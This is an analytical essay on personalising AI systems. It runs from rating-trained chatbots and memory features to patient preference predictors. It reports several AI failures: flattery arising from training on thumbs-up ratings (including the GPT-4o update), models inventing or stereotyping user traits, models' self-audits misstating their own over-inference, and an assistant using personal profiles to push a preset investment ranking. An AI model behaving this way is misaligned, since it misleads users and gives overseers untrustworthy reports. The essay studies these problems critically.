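Whether people prefer the resulting assistant matters more than how well their ratings are predicted. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) fitted a model to each user from ten of that user's responses, and human raters preferred its answers to those of the standard GPT-4o 67% of the time. Because the comparison was with a default model, the gain could have come from the individual's responses or from extra training on other people's preferences.

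Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, separated the two. In September 2025, almost two years after the original study, they brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries. Each talked to four chatbots side by side without knowing which was which:

- the original model, Llama 3.1 8B;
- the same model after training on all PRISM participants' ratings together;
- a personalised version, trained with a learned vector for each participant;
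- a Llama model that received a written description of the participant but no extra training.

Participants chose the best of four answers to their opening message. They then talked to all the chatbots for at least two minutes and rated each conversation from 0 to 100. They did this four times, on different kinds of subject.

| Chatbot | Chosen for its first answer | Rating compared with the original model |
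|---|---|---|
| Personalised training | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original model | 22.0% | – |
| Written description | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooled training accounted for about three quarters of the improvement in ratings. The personal vectors added a statistically significant 1.5 points out of 100, but when participants ranked the chatbots after talking to them, the two trained versions were too close to tell apart. People may share most of their tastes in chatbots. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that the pooled model may have looked personal when participants returned to their old subjects, because it had learned what people who ask about those subjects tend to like.

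The chatbots that used written descriptions did poorly, but they also gave the shortest answers, and most of the deficit disappeared once the researchers adjusted for length. Half of the participants in this condition got a larger version of Llama, but it was still an open model from 2024, and the researchers had not refined the instructions. Current assistants are far more capable and may use such descriptions much better, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether written profiles work in them. The base model's small size also limits what the experiment can show about personal vectors.

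Which chatbot appeared to win depended on the signal used. Participants' ratings and the amount they would pay for a subscription indicated the same favourite 72% of the time. Their explicit judgements agreed with behavioural signals, such as which chatbot they wrote to first, only about 30 to 39% of the time. A company that relied only on behaviour would often have inferred a different favourite from the one participants named.

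Participants also saw the description of a good AI that they had written in 2023, and 92% agreed that it still reflected what they wanted. Daily use of chatbots had risen from 5% to 32% in the meantime. Agreeing with a statement on a screen is weak evidence, as Wu's experiment with swapped choices showed. But here the words were the participants' own, and 47% accepted an offer to edit them. Most of the edits were small, which suggests that their general wishes stayed fairly stable.

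### Flattery and friendliness

Training on ratings changed the tone and content of the answers as well as their length. Kirk and colleagues had another language model score every chatbot's messages from 1 to 10 for several traits. The two trained versions scored higher than the other two for flattery (by 0.50), relationship-seeking, or presenting itself as a friend (0.63), and specific rather than generic content (0.46). Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of each trait, even after the researchers allowed for length.

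A one-point increase in specificity went with 4.9 more rating points, compared with 2.3 for flattery and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. Multiplied by how much each trait changed in the chatbots, these figures suggest that specificity added roughly 2.2 rating points, flattery 1.1 and relationship-seeking 0.7. So the higher ratings seem to have come mainly from a trait that most participants would endorse. But the training had no way to keep the specific content and leave out the flattery, because both raised ratings.

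The same thing happened on a much larger scale in April 2025, when OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Some expert testers had thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it.

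OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the launch. It believes the problem came from several changes that together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company therefore can't say how much of the problem the ratings alone caused. The trial users' approval may have been sincere. Someone who enjoys hearing that her business plan is brilliant can give the answer a thumbs up and still want, on reflection, an assistant that would point out the plan's flaw.

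### Testing on simulated users

Experiments with hundreds of returning participants are expensive, so researchers who develop personalised models usually test them on simulated users. The researchers give a language model a description of a person and prompt it to act and judge as that person would. Such a test compares two models' predictions about the person, and a high score shows only that the predictions agree.

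Kirk and colleagues checked this method by having GPT-4o play each of their participants. In one version, it read the participant's four real conversations and ranked them. In another, it held its own conversations with the four chatbots before ranking them. For comparison, the researchers used participants' own consistency, meaning how often the chatbot they ranked first was also the one they had rated highest.

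| Who picked the favourite | Agreement with the participant's ranking |
|---|---|
| The participant's own ratings | 68.8% |
| Simulated user who read the real conversations | 40.1% |
| Simulated user who held its own conversations | 32.3% |
| Chance | 25% |

The simulations did well for the group as a whole. The version that held its own conversations ranked the four chatbots in the same order as people had. This might be enough for a developer who only wants to know which model is more popular, but it is not enough for personalisation, which aims to find out what each individual wants. The simulated users predicted individual preferences only modestly better than guessing.

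The simulated users also behaved unlike the people they represented. Those who held their own conversations ranked the first chatbot in the list best 45% of the time and the last 7%, while people showed only a slight preference for the last position. The simulated users flattered the chatbots much more than people did, wrote more formally, and kept to stock policy debates such as universal basic income, while real participants also brought up subjects such as abortion and immigration. GPT-4o is an old model, and Kirk and colleagues note that newer simulation methods are more advanced. But even a better simulation would need checking against the actual person before anyone could treat its answers as that person's own.

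### Liking and wanting over a month

Both PRISM studies recorded what people thought of a chatbot within minutes of first talking to it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 adults, representative of the UK population, to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

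The researchers made five versions of one model, Llama 3.1 70B, by adding a list of numbers to its internal calculations at varying strengths. The friendliest version joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in getting to know the person. The most formal one behaved like a tool. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one version, and also randomly assigned half of the participants to talk about emotional matters and half to debate British politics.

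The experiment draws on a distinction in psychology between liking, the pleasure people get from an experience, and wanting, the drive to seek it out again. The two usually go together, but people can want something they no longer like, as when a gambler keeps playing long after it has stopped being fun. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how engaging and likeable participants found the chatbot. They measured wanting mainly by how sad participants were that the week's conversations were over and how likely they thought they were to seek companionship from an AI in future. Participants gave all answers on scales from 0 to 100.

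| Measure | Friendly versions compared with formal ones | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 on average | Lead fell from 11 points to 4 |
| Helpful | No clear difference | Difference stayed stable |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 on average | Fell for everyone, faster with friendly versions |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 on average | Rose for everyone, faster with friendly versions |
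| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship | +5.8 at the end | Measured only before and after |

The friendly versions lost their lead because participants found them slightly less engaging with each session, while people with formal versions came to like theirs more. Yet those with friendly versions became sadder about stopping and ended the month more inclined to seek companionship from an AI, after adjusting for how inclined they had been at the start. In a separate trial, people who had talked to a chatbot only once showed no such difference a month later. Four weeks with a friendly version did not measurably improve people's emotional or social health.

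Over time, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more but like it less, while 45% came to both want and like it more. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who used a friendly version instead of a formal one, one extra person would want the chatbot more while liking it less. If the conversations were also emotional, there would be one extra person for every 11.

Addiction is too strong a word for this. Participants' sadness rose mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose access to the chatbot, and sadness that something is ending is an indirect measure of wanting it. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies which found that people can form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but that the evidence does not establish true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

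The trial provides stronger evidence on the timing of ratings. A company that trained its assistant on ratings from first conversations would see an 11-point advantage for friendliness, almost three times what the same people would report after 20 sessions. The early ratings were accurate reports of how people felt that day, but it would be a mistake to treat them as preferences about an assistant that people will use for months. Collecting ratings again later would correct much of this error, although few rating systems do so.

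A company could also measure whether people want to come back, as Meta did with its survey question about returning to the platform. In this trial, that measure would have misled anyone concerned with enjoyment or well-being, because participants' wish for more grew while their pleasure faded. It would also have counted a wish that the chatbot had helped to create. Because participants were randomly assigned, those given formal versions show roughly what the others would have wanted without the friendliness, a baseline that real platforms lack. The extra interest in AI companionship is therefore a preference shift induced in real people, though a modest one. The trial did not measure whether participants were glad of the change.

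A moderately friendly version was the most engaging and produced the most attachment, while people reacted against the friendliest one. The researchers scored 100 models and found that the typical model released in 2025 was slightly less friendly than the moderate version, and that models had been getting friendlier each year. Training on first impressions would push models in that direction.

Half of the chatbots also received summaries of the participant's earlier conversations, with instructions to use them. When asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember them, participants answered 84 out of 100 on average with the summaries and 33 without. But the summaries had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the chatbot. Among participants whose chatbot had no summaries, those with a friendly version rated its memory 13 points higher. A user's feeling that an assistant knows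 them is therefore poor evidence that it has stored any information about them, or that the information is accurate.

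## Assistants that build a profile and act on it

OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude let users read and correct, as text, much of what the assistant has stored about them, which is impractical with a feed's list of numbers. But the text can contain conclusions as well as facts. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memory, meaning facts taken from a person's messages, from inference, meaning conclusions that the person never stated. A woman who asks for help with an email requesting sick leave has told the assistant that she wants time off, but the assistant can also guess at her job, her health and how she gets on with her manager.

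### What ChatGPT and Claude store

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes, which it wrote mainly when users asked it to remember something. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, these notes tended to go out of date, so since 2025 a background process has also selected what to keep from past chats. In June 2026, OpenAI made a stronger version of this process the basis of ChatGPT's memory. Claude now writes a short text file for each topic during the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*.

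Two help pages, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, describe what users can see and change.

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| What memory draws on | Past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail | Chats and longer tasks that the user hands to Claude |
| What the user can see | A summary that may leave things out, and the sources of some answers | A list of everything in memory, by topic |
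| What the user can change | Correct the summary, or edit and delete saved memories | Edit or delete any topic |
| Health, religion, politics and similar subjects | Can enter memory if the user shares them | Stay out of memory unless the user switches them on |
| Effect of deleting a chat | A saved memory made from it may remain | Memories made from it remain |

A ChatGPT user can correct a false statement in the summary, but ChatGPT may still use false information that the summary leaves out. The "Don't mention this again" option reduces later references to something without deleting its source. To remove a saved memory completely, the user has to delete the memory, delete the chat where it first came up, and remove the information from any files or connected apps that repeat it.

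Claude's default on sensitive subjects protects privacy more than accuracy. It should stop Claude from wrongly recording that a woman who looked up lymphoma for a friend has cancer herself, but it would not stop Claude from recording a taste in furniture that she doesn't have.

Some ChatGPT users preferred the older list. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one of them described using the list as "a lightweight configuration layer", or a set of standing instructions. A summary that the system keeps rewriting is less suitable for that. OpenAI lets some users switch back to the list.

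OpenAI also wants ChatGPT to act on "implicit preferences". In one example, ChatGPT gives local suggestions to someone who mentions living near San Francisco. In another, it plans a trip to Singapore and favours restaurants that take reservations "because you dislike cramped solo seating". The user may have said this, or ChatGPT may have inferred it from one complaint about a bar, and the answer doesn't show which. OpenAI evaluates memory by whether it carries useful facts forward, follows preferences and stays current. A memory could meet all three criteria and still include preferences the user never expressed.

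### From three facts to a furnished apartment

*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) measures how much models make up about users. Its benchmark, MirageBench, has 150 invented people with 15 attributes each, and gives the model only three facts about each person. For example, the model is told that Alex Chen is a software engineer at a Seattle startup, went rock climbing last weekend, and has a cat that knocked over a cup of coffee.

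The researchers gave these facts to 12 models and set each model six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift for the user or describing the user's home. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, then found 143,616 claims about the users in the answers and sorted them into four categories.

| Category | Basis of the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The user said it | Someone who called a climbing trip "amazing" enjoys climbing |
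| Reasonable | One common-sense step from what the user said | Someone still watching anime at 4 a.m. might be a night owl |
| Stereotype | What people associate with a group | A software engineer has a modern, functional apartment |
| Fabricated | Nothing | A climber with a cat wants to meet someone with a passion for adventure |

Over-inference means claims that go beyond what the user's disclosures support, which here covers the last two categories:

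over-inference rate = (stereotype claims + fabricated claims) / all claims about the user

The model has information about Alex's job but not their home, so when Alex asks for a description of the home, it uses its associations with software engineers and writes that the apartment "probably has a modern, functional design". If an assistant stored that sentence without the "probably", it might recommend minimalist furniture to someone who had never mentioned furniture. Even if Alex does live in such an apartment, the judge would count the claim as a stereotype because nothing Alex said supports it.

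Every model over-inferred, at rates ranging from 35.1% of claims for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. On average, 31.1% of claims were fabricated and 10.5% were stereotypes. The over-inference rate varied more by task than by model.

| Task | Grounded | Reasonable | Stereotype | Fabricated | Over-inference rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe my home | 15.0% | 27.2% | 19.8% | 38.0% | 57.8% |
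| Write me a letter of recommendation | 12.0% | 39.8% | 7.8% | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Say what stresses me most | 22.0% | 38.2% | 9.1% | 30.7% | 39.8% |
| Plan a weekend in a new city | 26.0% | 35.3% | 10.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| Write my dating profile | 34.0% | 37.5% | 4.5% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Choose my birthday gift | 40.0% | 32.9% | 8.8% | 18.3% | 27.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives the highest rate as 59%, slightly more than this count.)

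These figures probably overstate how much assistants invent in ordinary use, because most of the tasks encourage guessing. The prompt about the home asks what the model *thinks* it looks like, and a model writing a letter of recommendation has to praise something. The judge even counted claims that the request implied, such as that someone who wants a weekend itinerary is planning a trip. When the researchers asked the models to list what they could infer and explain why, the judge found at most 4.6% of the inferences incorrect. The gift task is a fairer test because a model can choose a gift based on the climbing alone, but more than a quarter of the claims still had no support.

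In other ways the benchmark is lenient. The judge accepted the claim that someone is a night owl as reasonable, though the only evidence was one night of anime. A human annotator labelled 400 of the claims and agreed with the judge 95% of the time on whether a claim was an over-inference. That suggests the judge applied the definitions as intended, but users might disagree with those definitions.

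Models over-inferred less about personas who defied expectations (37.0%) than about those who fitted them (44.8%). One persona who defied expectations was a male kindergarten teacher who knits and lifts weights in competitions. Since the models saw only the three facts, a surprising fact probably led them to make fewer further guesses. If so, assistants will invent more about people who seem typical.

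### Why a model's own audit can mislead

One safeguard is to have a model check its claims before storing them. Sun and colleagues tested this by having each model sort the claims in its own answers. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Over-inference rate by its own audit | Over-inference rate by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.1% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1% | 41.1% |
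| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.4% | 38.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.2% | 43.1% |

A buyer who trusted the audits would choose Qwen3-8B, which had the highest rate of over-inference according to the judge. Across all 12 models, the rank correlation between the two rates was −0.60, so models with lower rates in their own audits tended to have higher rates according to the judge. With so few models, the true correlation could be close to zero, but even then the audits wouldn't help a buyer choose between them.

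This is probably because some models are lenient and rate nearly all their guesses as reasonable, while stricter ones flag many of them. Similarly, a teacher's marks can show which of their pupils did best, but a class with high marks may just have a generous teacher.

A model's audit helps compare that model's own answers. If one answer contains more over-inference than is typical for the model and another contains less, the audit ranks them correctly 58% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. A company could therefore use an audit to catch some of the worst answers from a model it has already chosen.

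### Inferences that pile up

In a pilot, Sun and colleagues ran eight rounds of conversation in which the model updated a stored profile after each new message. GPT-5.5 went from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round to 125 after the eighth, and Claude Opus 4.6 went from 15.5 to 104.5. For nine of the 12 models, the number grew by a roughly constant amount each round, between 5 and 15 attributes. GPT-5.4 nano ended with about as many as it started with, because it replaced most of its entries every round.

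The pilot used only two personas. Models were instructed to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, so some growth was inevitable. But the researchers also found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because of a later contradiction, which the instructions don't explain. GPT-5.5, for example, kept "urban professional lifestyle" after the user described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun". This doesn't directly contradict the entry, since the user might have been to cities for work, but a careful reader would at least have begun to doubt it.

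OpenAI's background process is meant to deal with the related problem of outdated memories. It changes "going to Singapore in July" to "went to Singapore" once the date has passed. But an inference like "urban professional lifestyle" doesn't become false on a set date, so an assistant would have to detect that later messages don't fit it.

### Agents that choose for people

Errors in a profile matter more when an assistant acts on it. In PRISM-X, simulated users were only modestly better than chance at picking the chatbot a given person preferred. An agent that books a restaurant or buys a book for someone also relies on predicting what that person would prefer, and the person may not see the alternatives.

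Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, compared agents' choices with people's own. They began with data that 1,000 American Facebook users had shared for research between 2007 and 2012. For each user, GPT-4o chose one page from each of 50 pairs of Facebook pages that the user already followed. A generic agent received no information about the user. A personalised agent received the user's age and gender, ten other pages they followed, and a 20-line profile that GPT-4o had written from their status updates. As a baseline, the researchers picked one page from each pair at random, which gives a fair sample of the pages the user followed.

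Both agents leaned towards popular pages. The generic agent's choices were less distinctive than the user's record by 0.21 standard deviations, and the personalised agent's by 0.08. However, the personalised agent narrowed the range of topics more (by 0.31 standard deviations, against 0.21 for the generic agent).

These shifts are small, and they don't show that any single choice was wrong. Suppose someone follows both Eminem, who had 12,353 followers in the data, and Édith Piaf, who had 69. They may well prefer Eminem. But if an agent picks the more popular page whenever it can, its choices gradually stop reflecting their taste for artists like Piaf.

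In a later experiment, 348 people each picked 10 to 15 titles from lists of 150 films, books or podcasts. GPT-5 mini then chose from the same lists, either as a generic agent with no information about the person or as a personalised agent with a summary of their ChatGPT history. The generic agent's choices were again much less distinctive than people's own, but the personalised agent's were more distinctive, by 0.74 standard deviations, so the earlier result for personalised agents did not repeat.

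The lists the agents chose from may explain the difference. The Facebook agents could choose only pages that the person already followed, while the later lists deliberately mixed famous titles with obscure ones. An agent that had read about someone's interests could pick an obscure title that matched those interests, even if the person would have chosen a well-known film.

The agents also reproduced differences between people poorly. Agents for participants with unusual or varied tastes were generally no more likely than other agents to make unusual or varied choices. Agents that had seen a person's actual choices of the same kind, such as films, reproduced these differences better, but they also narrowed the range of choices more.

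Matz and colleagues measured how popular and how varied the choices were, but not whether people would have been happy with them. If an agent actually bought the book or started the podcast, its choice would enter the person's record, and a later profile could include it as something the person wanted.

### A personalised case for a preset ranking

An assistant can also use a profile to argue for a choice. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, tested this with 240 Americans who had invested in shares. Participants ranked three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, using real market data with the names removed. They then discussed the companies with GPT-5.4, which argued for a ranking and presented it as its own judgement. After the discussion, participants ranked the companies again.

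The researchers had fixed the assistant's ranking in advance by rotating through all six possible orders, so it did not depend on the participant. By chance, 14.6% of participants already agreed with it. For half of the participants, the assistant tied its arguments to the job, age, income, household and values they had entered in a questionnaire, while the facts about the companies stayed the same. It might remind someone that "you'd rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip".

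Rahman and colleagues measured movement by adding up how many places each company would have to move to turn one ranking into the other. If a participant ranked the companies B, A, C and the assistant argued for A, B, C, the distance between the two rankings was 2, and adopting the assistant's ranking counted as a movement of 2. The largest possible distance was 4.

| | General arguments | Arguments tied to the person |
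|---|---|---|
| Participants who changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Average movement towards the assistant's ranking | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| Shift in stated likelihood of investing, towards the assistant's ranking (points) | 27.4 | 27.6 |
| Trust in the assistant's performance (0–7) | 5.25 | 5.41 |
| How influenced participants felt (1–7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |

Personal arguments roughly doubled the odds that participants moved further towards the assistant's ranking. They had no detectable effect on how much participants trusted or liked the assistant or how correct they thought it was, though the experiment could have missed small effects. Participants noticed the influence but moved anyway. Matching the assistant's style to the participant's personality, which the researchers varied separately, had no clear effect on decisions.

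The profile in this experiment was accurate, since participants had filled it in themselves. But the assistant could use a participant's liking for things that last to argue for any of the six rankings. A participant who changed her mind might sincerely say that the new ranking suited her values, but she might have said the same about a different ranking if the assistant had argued for it.

It is less clear how much participants' preferences changed. Their ratings of how likely they were to invest changed as much without the personal arguments as with them. No money was at stake, and they ranked the companies again straight after the conversation. Even with neither form of personalisation, 26.7% changed their ranking. Some of them might have done so just from thinking again, but the experiment didn't test this.

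Participants who started furthest from the assistant's ranking moved towards it the most, partly because they had the most room to move. But they also rated it as less correct, so some may have moved towards it without being convinced. A company that looked only at users' ratings of the assistant would miss this kind of influence.

### Which inferences people accept

Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that shows people what a model could conclude about them. It extracts facts from the person's messages in their exported ChatGPT history and draws inferences from those facts. Like ASPECT, it shows the passages behind each inference. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users rated 215 inferences about themselves. They chose about half of these, and the tool added others that it scored as especially sensitive.

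Participants rated 77% of the inferences as accurate, and their average comfort with the inferences was 4 out of 5. The accuracy rating is compatible with the high rates of over-inference in MirageBench, because the tool could use whole chat histories. Participants also judged whether a statement was true, while MirageBench's judge assessed whether the evidence supported it. Some participants may have agreed too readily, as people did with invented labels, though here they could check each inference against their own messages.

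Even so, 14 of the 18 found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable. In 22 cases the inference was also inaccurate. One participant had pasted in a job description, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about them. Another had made a request once, and the tool inferred a regular habit. In 15 cases the inference was accurate but touched on something the person didn't want brought up, such as unpublished research. Comfort was lowest, at 1.74, for inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, compared with an average of 3.17 for those that were intrusive but expected.

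Many objections were about why the participant had written the original message. One participant had brainstormed ideas for a course on acting for business and did not accept that this showed an interest in acting. People often write to an assistant to get a task done, so their messages may reflect the task more than their own preferences.

Participants were fairly comfortable with the AI company using inferences to improve conversations (3.75), but much less comfortable with advertisers using them to target ads (2.58) or outside tools using them to act on the person's behalf (2.34). Each question paired a recipient with a use, so it's impossible to tell from the ratings whether the recipient or the use mattered more.

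Participants wanted to correct false inferences, to keep some accurate ones but restrict who could use them, and to have inferences that were useful for only one task expire afterwards. Some wanted the company to ask before sharing anything with outsiders, and one wanted to approve an outside tool's actions, at least at first. ChatGPT and Claude already let users make corrections. Claude also shows a notice when it saves something on a sensitive topic, so the user can review it.

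The study had few participants, and most used AI every day. The tool's inferences may also differ from those that ChatGPT makes and uses. Monteiro and colleagues warn that asking permission for every action could become too much work for users. Restricting some kinds of inference by default would save effort. Participants were less comfortable with the AI company using inferences about their relationships (3.11) than about their interests (4.17). But people differed so much within each category that banning either kind completely would block inferences that some want.

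## Predicting the wishes of patients who cannot speak

A ChatGPT user can correct a false statement about herself in the memory summary, but a patient in a coma cannot correct what other people think she wants, even when her life depends on it. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) describe S, a married woman of 26 whose heart stopped at home one morning. Six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state and depended on a feeding tube. She had left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagreed strongly about whether she would have wanted doctors to keep feeding her.

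### Choosing as the patient would have chosen

Many Western countries follow roughly the same steps when patients cannot speak for themselves, according to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*. Doctors first look for an advance directive, in which a person records treatment wishes while still able to decide. If there is none, a surrogate, usually the next of kin, tries to make the decision the patient would have made, a standard called substituted judgement. A surrogate who knows too little for that chooses whatever seems best for the patient. In the United States, at least 70% of deaths in intensive care follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, and only about 5% of patients can make that decision themselves.

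*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgement into a question of fact (what would the patient have decided?) and a moral claim (that others ought to decide the same way). A predictor can help only with the question of fact. S's parents could accept that she would have refused the feeding tube and still think her family's wishes should count for something.

Nobody can find out what S wants now, so researchers test surrogates on imagined cases. For example, they ask someone who can still decide what she would want if her heart stopped while she was in a coma after a stroke, and separately ask her surrogate to predict her answer. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler combined 16 such studies, with 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired answers from 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates were right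 about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than the next of kin the law would appoint, and discussing treatment beforehand did not improve accuracy.

Some individual studies from the 1990s had found that discussion helped. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which prior discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy, and a 1997 study in which surrogates predicted better after listening to the patient talk about values.

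Whether 68% is good depends on how much patients agree with one another. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of imagined strokes with the same main title as the review, compared the answers of 200 pairs. The last column of the table shows how often someone would have been right by predicting the most common answer for every patient.

| Choice offered to the patient | Surrogates right | Most common answer right |
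|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug, or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Procedure to remove the clot, or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| Joining a standard clinical trial, or the drug | 74% | 78.5% |
| Joining an adaptive clinical trial, or the drug | 49% | 58% |

Surrogates did worse than the fixed answer every time. A statistic called kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none beyond chance. In the first scenario, 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of surrogates chose the drug, so patients and surrogates paired at random would agree 95.1% of the time. The real pairs agreed 96% of the time, which gives

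κ = (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18

That was the highest of the four kappas, and the lowest was −0.02. These surrogates knew the patients but seem to have known very little about how the patients' wishes differed from other people's.

### Asking what similar people want

If the most common answer is right so often, doctors could find out what it is and use it. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) tested a rule based only on the patient's prognosis. It predicted that people would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. On some scenarios from the earlier studies, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. These scenarios were probably easier to predict than the others in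 those studies. Many also gave the prognosis only in words such as "unlikely", which the researchers had to classify as good or bad.

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, the predictor would start with a large survey asking people what treatment they would want in various situations and recording their age, gender, education, religion, values and relevant experiences. A statistical model would then relate these characteristics to people's wishes. A doctor could enter an incapacitated patient's characteristics and condition and get the probability that the patient would want a given treatment.

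The method resembles a recommender's guess based on similar users, and it makes mistakes about people who are unlike their group. In one national survey, 75% of 1,311 American adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A rule that predicts refusal for everyone is wrong about everyone in the remaining quarter. Adding age or religion to the rule helps only as far as it separates people who would refuse from those who would not.

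Hospitals have plenty of do-not-resuscitate orders, which tell staff not to restart a patient's heart, and training a model on these would be cheaper than running a survey. But Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have such an order, and *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) attributes this to historical mistrust as well as to cultural differences in what people want. A model cannot separate the two causes from the orders alone. It might attribute a wish for resuscitation to a man who had no order because he feared that doctors would give up on him too soon.

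### A model of one patient

Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, propose a personalised version that they call the P4. It would be a language model with further training on material by or about one person. It would work roughly like this:

1. The patient, while able to decide, says which sources the system may use. Failing that, a surrogate gives permission.
2. The developers collect the material. It could include emails, blog posts, social media activity, past treatment decisions and transcripts of conversations with doctors. More directly, it could include the person's answers to questions about imagined treatments, or choices in a game that makes her trade one value against another. Relatives could add their own answers after she loses capacity.
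3. They fine-tune the model on this material. They can give medical records more influence than, say, shopping history by running the model through the records more times.
4. Doctors or relatives describe the situation and ask what the patient would want.
5. The model returns a treatment preference, a prediction of how she would want others to decide (for example, how much say her family should have), and an estimate of how strong and certain these preferences are.
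6. The surrogate and doctors weigh this along with everything else they know.

A population predictor might report that most women of S's age and background would refuse the feeding tube. The P4 might report, based on what S wrote, that she would want to keep it. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) replies to the P4's critics and says that its proposers have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype.

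### Getting the answer right for the wrong reasons

Some philosophers think a surrogate respects a patient's autonomy by choosing what she would have chosen, however the surrogate works that out. Others think the method matters. In the strongest version of their view, a decision should rest only on reasons, values and evidence that the patient would have taken into account. On that version, if S would have decided on the basis of her faith, her surrogate should not rely on the wishes of other women of 26, even if those wishes correctly predict her choice.

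Earp and colleagues think the P4 largely escapes this objection because it uses the patient's own material. To critics who say a machine cannot appreciate a patient's reasons, they reply that we don't require this of relatives. If a man has told his daughter that he would refuse treatment in a coma, she can pass this on without knowing his reasons, and few people would say she had failed to respect him. Many patients can't explain their own preferences either.

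That is a good reply about understanding, but the example depends on the man having told her. His statement was an act meant to guide others, unlike a prediction from his emails. The philosopher Marco Annoni holds that respect for autonomy requires preferences that the patient expressed through an act of self-determination, such as an advance directive, rather than attitudes that someone else detects in the patient's messages.

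Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the P4 fails even by its proposers' standards. If the patient's messages contain her views on the decision, relatives would do better to read them. Otherwise, the model relies on patterns from its general training. For example, it might have learned that people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support. Its answer would then look personal but be based on population patterns, much as assistants invent details about users from a few facts.

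The dilemma is a strong objection to a model trained on emails, but a weaker one to a model trained on a person's choices between imagined treatments. One choice may not settle a new case, but many together can show how someone weighs survival against independence. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) provides some evidence for this from a different kind of moral choice, who should receive a donated organ. A small neural network trained on 20 of a person's decisions correctly predicted 82% of their other decisions in one setting and 76% in another. Language models that saw the same 20 examples in their prompts improved little or not at all. The choices therefore contained information about the individual that the language models did not reliably extract. The researchers did not fine-tune the language models on the examples, so the result does not rule out a P4.

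Patients may also care how others arrive at the prediction. Someone might accept a model based on her answers to a medical questionnaire but hate doctors consulting her Facebook posts. Earp and colleagues would let people exclude sources or refuse the P4 altogether. These options protect people who think about the prediction in advance, who are also the most likely to write an advance directive.

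### Words written for someone else

People rarely write emails or posts to tell a doctor how to treat them. Critics of the P4 point out that people curate what they post on social media, and that fear of judgement affects what they say in public. Earp and colleagues reply that the P4 does not have to use such posts, that some people express themselves more honestly online than face to face, and that advance care planning has the same problem. For example, a patient who fills in a form beside her daughter may make herself sound more devoted to family than she is.

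Marchegiani describes a harder case. For most of her life, a woman belonged to a church that taught her that withdrawing life support is a sin, and she often repeated this to her family. She had recently begun to doubt it but told only a close friend. Then a car crash left her unconscious with brain damage. A model trained on all her messages would probably reproduce the view she expressed most often, which was the one she was abandoning. Training also discards each message's date and recipient, and whether she was joking. Giving private messages more weight wouldn't help, since she expressed both views in private.

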